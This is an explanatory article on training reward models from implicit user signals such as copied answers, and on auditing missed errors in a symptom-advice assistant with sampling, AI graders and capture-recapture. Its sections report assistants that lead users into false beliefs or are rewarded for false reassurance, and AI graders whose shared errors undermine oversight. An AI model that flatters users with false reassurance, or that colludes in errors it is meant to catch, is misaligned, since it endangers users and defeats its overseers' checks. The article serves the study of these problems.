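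For example, suppose users like 60 of 100 answers and copy a quarter of those, which leaves 15 copied and 85 uncopied. The 15 copied answers count as 60 liked answers and −45 disliked ones. The 85 uncopied answers all count as disliked, which brings the disliked total to 85 − 45 = 40, the correct number. To use this correction, the developer has to know e, the fraction of liked answers that users copy.

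### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated AI answers. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback of overall quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF of severity of harm. They turned each rating into liked or disliked, simulated which liked answers users would copy, and trained on the copies alone. They then compared the predictions with the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

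| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (uncopied means disliked) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best propensity-based method | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
| Best positive-unlabelled or noisy-label method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM without the "liked but not inclined" group | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM with the propensity network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
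| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The naive method performs poorly, even with a larger language model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 0.613 with a 32-billion-parameter model, while ImplicitRM scored 0.755 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The correction helps most when copies are rare. On UltraFeedback, it beat the naive method by about 0.65 when users copied 10 per cent of the answers they liked, and by about 0.10 when they copied 90 per cent.

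ImplicitRM's lead over the best existing method is much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.05. One existing method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Disabling either part of ImplicitRM lowered its R² below that of the best existing method on all three datasets, so both parts contribute to the result.

The researchers then used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two small assistants and sent them harmful requests from three public tests. The larger assistant responded safely to 84, 90 and 77 per cent of the requests when trained with the naive reward model, and to 93, 97 and 88 per cent when trained with ImplicitRM. An AI judge counted any refusal as safe, so an assistant that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The scores don't show whether the training made the assistants refuse harmless requests.

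### What the simulation left out

The simulated users lacked the varied copying habits that ImplicitRM is meant to handle. According to the appendix, a user's chance of being inclined to act depended only on the true label. It was 100 per cent for a liked answer and 50 per cent for a disliked one. The second figure did not affect the log, because users never copied disliked answers, even when inclined to act. The researchers then hid or revealed copies at random to reach a chosen rate. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of a copy, as standard positive-unlabelled learning assumes.

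In that case, a model that predicts copies would rank the answers correctly, given enough data, and only its scale would be wrong. R² penalises a wrong scale, so part of ImplicitRM's large lead over the naive method may come from rescaling. Rescaling probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because ImplicitRM still did better in the later safety training, which compared several answers to the same prompt and so depended less on scale.

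Wang and colleagues also interpret the drop in performance from freezing the propensity network as evidence that copying rates vary between answers. But a frozen network could do equally badly because it is fixed at the wrong overall rate. A fairer test would give code, facts and chat different copying rates.

### A guarantee that needs the answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they knew what every user liked. The proof assumes that the group shares are correct. But the shares come from the two networks, and the proof does not show that training will make them correct.

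The log may not contain enough information to find them. Suppose users copy a certain kind of answer 18 per cent of the time. Many explanations fit:

| Users who like it | Users inclined to act | Predicted copying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% |
| 18% | 100% | 18% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Training that starts from any of these rows will stay there, because the prediction already matches the log. If both networks start at 50 per cent, they receive identical updates and both end at about 42 per cent, since 0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.18. The formulas treat the two networks alike, so swapping them would not change the fit, and more data would not favour one row over another.

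In the last row, users like everything and copying depends only on habit. Bekker and colleagues warned that a loss of this kind can fall to zero for a model that rates every case as positive. ImplicitRM holds the shares fixed during each update, which removes the direct incentive to move toward that solution, but the solution still fits the log perfectly. The ambiguity probably did little harm in the simulation, because the copying rate rose with liking.

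Positive-unlabelled learning has long had this problem. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that missing labels can mean either that positives are rare or that they seldom get labelled, and lists assumptions that would let us tell which. One is that some recognisable group contains only positives. For example, if everyone likes code that passes all its tests, and users copy 60 per cent of such code, then the propensity for code is 60 per cent.

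When propensities vary, Bekker and colleagues also require that they depend on fewer features than the preference does. For example, a developer might assume that the inclination to copy depends only on the type of task, while liking depends on the whole answer, and then estimate separate propensities for code, factual questions and chat. In simulations on eight datasets, where the researchers knew which features affected labelling, an alternating procedure much like ImplicitRM's recovered the propensities with a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. ImplicitRM has no such restriction, because both its networks take the full text as input.

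Clicks on search results pose the same difficulty, since people click on a result partly because it is relevant and partly because it is near the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses models that add a score for relevance to a score for position. If a page always appears in first place, a relevance of 2 and a position effect of 1 predict the same clicks as a relevance of 1 and a position effect of 2. A search engine can separate the two by sometimes showing the page in a different position, or by relying on similar pages that appear in several positions. An AI developer can't separate copying from liking this way, because the inclination to copy depends largely on the answer itself. For example, people won't start pasting a comforting reply into a document because it has moved to a different part of the screen.

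### Copying a wrong answer

Even if the developer knew every propensity, the method would recover only what users liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every copy as a sign of genuine approval, and suggest that future work could allow for mistakes such as misclicks. That wouldn't solve the problem of false reassurance, because people who copy it usually mean to. A man who is wrongly told that his chest pain is indigestion may be relieved and copy the answer to send to his wife. ImplicitRM would correctly count that answer as liked, with certainty, even though it is false.

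The correction could make an assistant more reassuring. Suppose users like 95 per cent of reassuring answers, whether or not they are true, and 60 per cent of answers that tell them to see a doctor, and they copy a tenth of the answers they like. The naive method would learn scores of 9.5 and 6 per cent, so reassurance would lead by 3.5 points. A perfect correction would restore the scores to 95 and 60 per cent, a lead of 35 points, but true and false reassurances would still score the same. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, training would then push the assistant harder towards reassurance.

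The safety experiment does not show this problem because its simulated users copied only answers rated less harmful in the dataset. A real person who asks for help with malware is more likely to copy working instructions than a refusal.

Real users' ratings depend heavily on whether they notice the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average when the text contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

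The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate one. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people mark down only the errors they discover. In 0.048 per cent of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They consider this a lower bound because many cases leave no such signs.

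A reward model trained on more than raw ratings may not inherit all of the bias. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts, designed to tempt an assistant into such behaviour, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answer it scored highest, out of up to 32, did not change the rate of the behaviour much in either direction.

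The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions at Meta had a related weakness. People gave hearts to, among other things, factual answers they perceived as correct, but the model appeared poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

### Other signals in the log

Several recent projects use richer feedback than copies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its context. If the complaint lowers a word's probability, the method trains the model to make that word less likely. This gives much more detail than a thumbs-down, but only if the user notices the mistake. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM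 Dialogues*, using the content of such feedback helped on short questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and eye tracking, partly because many chat systems have hardly any clicks to learn from. These signals might help with the four groups by showing whether someone read an uncopied answer with interest, but they would not show whether the answer was true. According to *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), existing user feedback datasets generally attach feedback to a single turn or reduce it to one overall signal, which makes it hard to record an outcome that arrives weeks later.

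Outcomes are more useful when the log includes failures. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small models to choose from a list of options, using a log that recorded only whether the chosen option was right. Yuan trained each model's stated probability for its choice to match the outcome, so a failure lowered that probability. A common practice is to train only on the successes.

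In 5,000 simulated interactions using the Banking77 dataset, learning from failures as well as successes raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The difference was greater among confident answers. When the models answered only if they were at least 95 per cent confident, the one trained only on successes answered 916 of every 1,000 questions and got about 53 wrong. The one that also learned from failures answered 743 and got about 10 wrong. These figures come from a single training run of each model.

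Yuan's method needs a record of failures, such as a customer reopening a support ticket. Without one, the developer of a symptom assistant would train mostly on apparent successes, including false reassurances that users approved.

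## Which methods carry over to AI assistants

A developer who has no record of an assistant's failures can create one by having doctors examine some of the people the assistant reassured. A bank cannot create such a record for the applicants it refused. The table compares the cases so far.

| Case | Decision that hides the truth | Does the truth exist anyway? | Are the propensities known? | Time to verify | Correction |
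|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Refusal | No, a refused applicant has nothing to repay | Only for loans approved at random | Months | Reject inference, random approvals |
| Card payments | Blocking | Partly: the buyer is a fraudster or isn't, but no dispute follows | Yes, Stripe sets them | Weeks or months | Random release, with weights |
| Bail | Jail | No, a jailed defendant cannot miss court | No, but judges differ | Until the trial | Comparing judges |
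| Cancer screening | A clear result | Yes | Yes, if the programme draws people at random | Soon with a biopsy, up to two years by follow-up | Weighted verification, cancer registries |
| Copied answers | The user does nothing | Yes, the user has an opinion | No, only estimated | Seconds, if someone asks | Estimating who was inclined to copy |
| Symptom advice | Reassurance | Yes | Yes, if the developer draws people at random | Days with an examination | An audit sample |

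The third column matters most. To get its data, Monedo had to lend to applicants it would normally refuse. But an illness exists whatever the assistant said about it, so the developer can collect data without making anyone's advice worse, by leaving the advice unchanged and choosing at random which cases to check.

This makes reject inference largely unnecessary, because a developer who can find out the truth has little reason to guess it. Begg and Greenes's correction from medical screening transfers most directly. It uses each verified person to represent similar unverified people. Known-answer tests, contraction and hindsight simulation are still useful, but none of them counts the missed illnesses among real users.

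An examination shows only whether the person is ill at the time, so it has to happen before a passing infection clears up. It also cannot show how much harm the delay did, because nobody sees what would have happened with different advice from the assistant.

### Four hundred examinations

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn with known probabilities and verified whether or not anyone complained. The invented assistant reassured 9,000 people, 200 of whom were ill. Suppose a risk score based on the conversations marks 1,000 of them as risky-looking and 8,000 as safe-looking, and that 150 of the ill people are in the risky-looking group and 50 in the safe-looking group. The developer knows the size of each group but not how many ill people it contains, and can pay for 400 examinations.

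If doctors examine n people from a group of N and find that a share p are ill, the estimated number of missed illnesses in the group is N × p. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

N × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For two groups, the developer adds the estimates, and the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

| Who is examined | Missed illnesses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
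|---|---|---|
| 400 drawn from all 9,000 | 9 | 66 |
| 300 risky-looking, 100 safe-looking | 46 | 66 |
| 200 risky-looking, 200 safe-looking | 31 | 51 |
| 145 risky-looking, 255 safe-looking | 23 | 49 |
| 400 risky-looking | 60 | No estimate |

Concentrating on suspicious cases finds more ill people, but in the second row it does not improve the estimate. Each safe-looking person examined there stands for 80 people. There is a 53 per cent chance that the 100 examinations find nobody ill and a 34 per cent chance that they find one person, so the estimate for the safe-looking group is usually 0 or 80, when the true number is 50. In the last row, the developer learns nothing about 8,000 people who have a quarter of the missed illnesses.

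Checking suspicious cases is a good way to catch errors and a bad way to count them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the cases that nobody reviewed:

remaining error rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the overall error rate, R the share of errors that the review catches, and b the share of cases reviewed. If the developer examines 400 risky-looking people, the error rate among the rest falls from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, whereas random examinations would leave it unchanged. But the developer cannot calculate R without knowing the total number of errors, and estimating that requires checking some safe-looking cases.

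Of the 400 checks, assigning 145 to the risky-looking group and 255 to the safe-looking one gives the smallest standard error. This split follows Neyman allocation, which assigns checks in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is the proportion being estimated. The formula gives 357 for the risky-looking group and 630 for the safe-looking one. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies this idea to testing language models.

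But the rule needs p, which the audit is supposed to estimate. A pilot of 100 safe-looking people would find no illness more than half the time, and the rule would then assign that group no further checks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research in which allocation based on a small pilot did worse than an equal split. In this example, the equal split is almost as precise as the best one and finds more people who are ill, so it is a sensible default.

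Even with the best split, the standard error is 49, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 100 to 300 missed illnesses, which puts the assistant's sensitivity between 50 and 74 per cent. This range is wide but still far more informative than the 100 per cent estimate from the clinic results. If the developer repeated the audit on ten such batches of users, the standard error of the average would fall to about 16.

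If an audit of n randomly chosen cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, because a rate of 3/n would produce a clean sample about 5 per cent of the time. A hundred clean checks in the safe-looking group would be compatible with up to 240 missed illnesses, and 255 clean checks with up to 94. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean checks.

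### An audit that runs every day

Pinterest has run audits of this kind daily for over a year to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a model. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample. A different AI model then labels those items, people check some of the labels, and the company applies inverse propensity weights.

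Sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it narrowed the uncertainty range by about 46 per cent. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample heavily on the riskiest items, made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Making the score less accurate widened the range by up to 63 per cent but left the estimate almost unbiased. A developer can therefore safely use an imperfect risk score, as long as it is used only to choose the sample.

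Dobi and colleagues also report that measured violation rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaint counts are a poor guide to violation rates there too.

A developer can also update the risk score as results come in. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each new case to label using everything learned so far. Like Pinterest, they weight the results and keep every remaining case's chance of selection above zero. Across eight datasets, their method usually beat one that considered cases in a fixed order. It sometimes did better and sometimes worse than simpler methods, including uniform sampling.

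### Graders who see only the conversation

Examinations are expensive, so a developer may prefer to have doctors read the conversations and judge whether the advice was reasonable given what the user wrote. That standard is fair to the assistant, which had no other information, but it doesn't show which users were ill.

Experts also make mistakes, and when errors are rare, their false alarms matter most. Suppose the doctors did as well as the experts in the teaching-video study, who caught 44 per cent of errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct cases. Reading all 9,000 conversations, they would object to 88 of the 200 false reassurances and 880 of the 8,800 correct ones. That makes 968 objections, almost five times the actual number of false reassurances.

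Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction. If r is the share of errors that the reader catches and f the share of correct cases that the reader objects to, then

true error rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If r is 0.44 and f is 0.10, this gives 2.2 per cent, or 200 people. But if the developer wrongly believed f was 0.09, the estimate would be about 450 people, and if they believed it was 0.11, the estimate would be negative. Expert reading is therefore better for deciding whom to examine than for counting missed illnesses.

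AI graders can read every conversation cheaply, but their uncorrected verdicts have the same fault. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme example of a grader that labels every answer correct, and so reports perfect accuracy no matter how many are wrong.

Prediction-powered inference corrects such a grader with a small, randomly drawn sample of verified cases. Let f be the grader's verdict on a case (1 for a missed illness, 0 otherwise), y the truth and λ a number that sets how much the grader counts. Then

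estimated error rate = average of λf over all cases + average of (y − λf) over the verified cases

The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator from the discussion of card payments. For any fixed λ, the estimate stays unbiased even when the grader is biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the developer does not need to model r and f separately, which is a practical advantage.

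*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the grader reduces the number of verified cases needed by a share roughly equal to R², the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If the developer uses the risk score as the grader, R² is only about 0.09, and the standard error of 400 random checks falls from 66 to 63. A grader that caught 160 of the 200 missed illnesses and wrongly flagged only 90 of the 8,800 correct reassurances would have an R² of 0.50. The standard error would then be about 47, the same as for 800 random checks without a grader.

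If the grader predicts people's ratings well on some kinds of case and poorly on others, the developer can reduce human review further by having people check a smaller share of the cases it predicts well. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds the largest reductions when the difference in accuracy is large.

The correction can fail in two ways. First, a small sample may include none of the cases the grader misses. If the grader always clears people with one kind of illness, and 40 of the 9,000 people have it, there is a 16 per cent chance that 400 random examinations include none of them. Second, and more seriously, the formula corrects the grader towards whatever the developer treats as the truth. If doctors "verify" cases by reading the same conversations and miss the same illnesses, the result will still be wrong, however precise it is.

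A developer may want to choose which AI labels are good enough to train on, rather than estimate a rate. *Selective Labeling with False Discovery Rate Control* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI's uncertainty about each new case with its uncertainty on cases it is known to have got wrong. The method accepts a label only if the AI is clearly more certain about the new case, and it can limit the average share of accepted labels that are wrong. One model got 29 per cent of questions from medical entrance exams wrong, but the method accepted about half of its labels, of which about 10 per cent were wrong. The method assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the verified ones.

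However, a limit of 10 per cent is useless for catching false reassurances. Only 2.2 per cent of the 9,000 reassurances were wrong, so a developer could accept them all as correct, stay well within the limit and find none of the missed illnesses.

### Checkers that miss the same cases

Developers often have one AI model check another and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share that both accept as

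p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The invented assistant reassured 200 of the 500 seriously ill users, or 40 per cent. Suppose an AI grader would also miss 40 per cent of these users. If its errors were independent of the assistant's, it would flag 120 of the 200 cases the assistant missed. At a correlation of 0.5 it would flag 60, and at a correlation of 1 it would flag none.

Choosing a grader from another company helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the activity, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

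Adding judges does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items. High confidence does little to rule out shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three AI judges repeated another system's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

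*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend has continued, AI graders have become less independent as they have become more accurate.

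Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth by showing both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But a grader that accepts "this headache is harmless" will usually reject "this headache needs a doctor", so its verdicts are consistent whether or not they are right.

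### Counting what two sources both missed

Capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate what both missed. Suppose one checker finds 100 missed illnesses, a second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second checker then found 40 per cent of the first one's cases. If the two work independently, the second should also have found 40 per cent of all cases, so the total is 80/0.4 = 200. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives the number missed by both sources as bc/a, where a is the number on both lists and b and c are the numbers on only one. In this example, that is 60 × 40/40 = 60.

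The method fails badly when both checkers are unable to detect the same kind of case. Suppose there are 200 illnesses, and half of them leave no trace in the conversation. Of the other 100, one AI checker finds 80 and another finds 70, with 56 found by both. The estimated total is 80 × 70/56 = 100, which is half the true number.

The uncertainty range does not show that the estimate from the two graders with the blind spot is wrong. Chapman's version of the formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses, gives a 95 per cent range of 166 to 231 for the independent checkers and 94 to 106 for these graders. The wrong estimate looks more precise because the graders agree so much.

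Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in runs where the true number was known. The two sources were a pair of activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed by the end of each run. The 95 per cent range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs were excluded for technical problems, and counting those as failures makes it 269 of 300. With the two activity logs alone, the range included the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had interrupted both logs.

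In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20 per cent more of the actions that the final record could not show. The range was then hardly any wider, but it included the truth only 19 per cent of the time. Theodoro concludes that the method needs a different kind of source, and that one cannot tell from the method's output when it has failed.

For symptom advice, an AI grader and hospital records would make a better pair than two AI graders. They would still not be independent, because severe illness is both easier to spot in a conversation and more likely to put someone in hospital. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that such positive dependence makes the estimate too low, and quotes earlier work saying that independence cannot be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*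 recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess the dependence. Since the bias is likely downwards, a developer could treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

### Asking users what happened

A developer could also message people a week later and ask how they are. This costs little and reaches people who would never complain, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the developer messages all 9,000 reassured users, 200 of whom are ill. If 40 per cent of the healthy users reply but only 20 per cent of the ill ones do, because some are in hospital, then 40 of the 3,560 replies come from ill people. Applying that proportion to all 9,000 users gives an estimate of about 100 missed illnesses, half the true number.

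That calculation also assumes that everyone who is ill knows it, so follow-up questions suit illnesses that become obvious within days, such as an asthma attack. For illnesses that take longer to notice, a developer would need medical records, just as breast screening programmes use cancer registries. In either case, phoning a random sample of the people who didn't reply would show how different they are from those who did.

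### Putting audit results into the reward model

Once doctors have examined someone, the developer can use the result to build a training pair from the user's question, with one answer that reassures and one that escalates. The developer marks the reassuring answer as preferred if the person was healthy and the escalating answer if the person was ill.

Each pair needs an inverse propensity weight. The weight is about 7 in the risky-looking group, which had 145 examinations, and about 31 in the safe-looking group, which had 255. Without these weights, the reward model would learn from a sample in which 5.8 per cent of people were ill, when the true rate among reassured users is 2.2 per cent.

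The pairs also need to reflect how serious each error is. In the risky-looking group, 85 per cent of people were healthy, so reassurance is preferred in 85 per cent of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores reassurance 1.7 points above escalation, and the trained model still reassures people who have a 15 per cent chance of serious illness. If a missed illness counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, as before, the weighted totals are 850 for reassurance and 7,500 for escalation, and escalation leads by 2.2 points. In the safe-looking group, the totals are 7,950 for reassurance and 2,500 for escalation, so reassurance still leads by 1.2 points.

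Escalating everyone in the risky-looking group would add 850 false alarms but prevent 150 missed illnesses, reducing total harm from 10,700 units to 4,050. But the developer should apply the factor of 50 only once. A model trained on these weights would estimate the risk in the safe-looking group at 24 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, and anyone who mistook that for a real probability and applied the factor again would send everybody to a doctor.

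Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If 40 of the safe-looking people examined had headaches and one was ill, that case would count as 50 and the 39 healthy people as 39 in total. The reward model would learn to escalate headaches because of a single person. A developer should therefore pool several audits before acting on results from a small group.

Some researchers choose labels for their value in training, not for measurement. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first trained models on mathematics problems without true labels, using each model's own most common answer as the label. Performance improved briefly and then collapsed, as wrong labels reinforced the errors that had produced them. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

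The remedy obtains true labels for 20 per cent of the problems, chosen by a program that predicts where a correction would change training most. It discards other doubtful problems and weights the remaining labels by their estimated reliability. This consistently beat training without true labels. It would work less well for false reassurance, because an assistant that confidently gives the same wrong advice every time would look reliable, and the program would not select that case for a true label. Choosing some cases to check at random would guard against this.

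Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied which situations to label when a program learns a multi-step task and treats every unlabelled situation as worth zero. The most useful labels kept the program on a good path or helped it recover after leaving one. Choosing situations uniformly at random worked surprisingly well in some tasks, where rarely visited situations mattered a lot.

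### When the assistant changes

Audit results apply only to the version of the assistant that was audited. Suppose the next version no longer asks whether the user has vomited, so 500 people who would have looked risky now look safe. If 15 per cent of them are ill, the safe-looking group grows to 8,500 people with 125 missed illnesses, but the rate from the old audit would give only 53. The new version may also write answers unlike any in the training pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

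In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) analyse this problem in a simplified model of learning and prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One part of this limit depends on the recorded data, and more labels cannot reduce it. The other part depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would encounter, so labels on situations that the trained policy will no longer encounter help little.

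Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Zhang and colleagues label cases that are both uncertain and likely to lead to situations that currently score well. They also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward, which makes the policy less likely to exploit uncertain predictions. A developer of a symptom assistant could use both methods, but should still audit each new version before relying on labels from the old one. The penalty depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate, and a reward model can make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty for a kind of case that no audit has included.

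### Consent, and warning the people who were misled

Pinterest's audit requires no contact with users. It samples content, its labels do not include users' identities, and no label leads to action against anyone. In a medical audit, by contrast, the developer must know how to reach the person, an examiner must see details of their health, and a bad result has to lead to action.

The audit requires users' consent, preferably before the assistant gives its advice, so that their decision doesn't depend on the advice or how they felt afterwards. People who refuse have no chance of being audited (a propensity of zero), so the audit cannot represent them. Examiners need only the part of the conversation about the symptom, and the developer can store the results separately from users' names once nobody needs to contact those users.

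People who agree to an appointment may still not turn up. In the design with 255 safe-looking people, each represents about 31 people. If 50 of them don't attend, the number of additional missed illnesses could be anywhere from 0 to about 1,570, based on the records alone. Reminders, home visits and paid travel may therefore improve the audit more than extra invitations would.

The same design would find about 23 ill people whom the assistant had reassured. The developer should tell them and help them get care without waiting for the statistics. Their later recovery is then weak evidence about the original advice, so the examiner has to record the verdict on the day of the examination.

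The audit also implies that about 177 more people are ill, but not which ones. About 128 of them are among the 855 unexamined people who looked risky. Advising all 855 to see a doctor would cause 727 false alarms, but if each missed illness counts as 50 units of harm, it could prevent up to 6,400 units. About 48 are among the 7,745 unexamined people who looked safe. Warning all of them would cause nearly 7,700 false alarms and prevent at most 2,400 units of harm, so with these harm values the developer would leave their advice unchanged.
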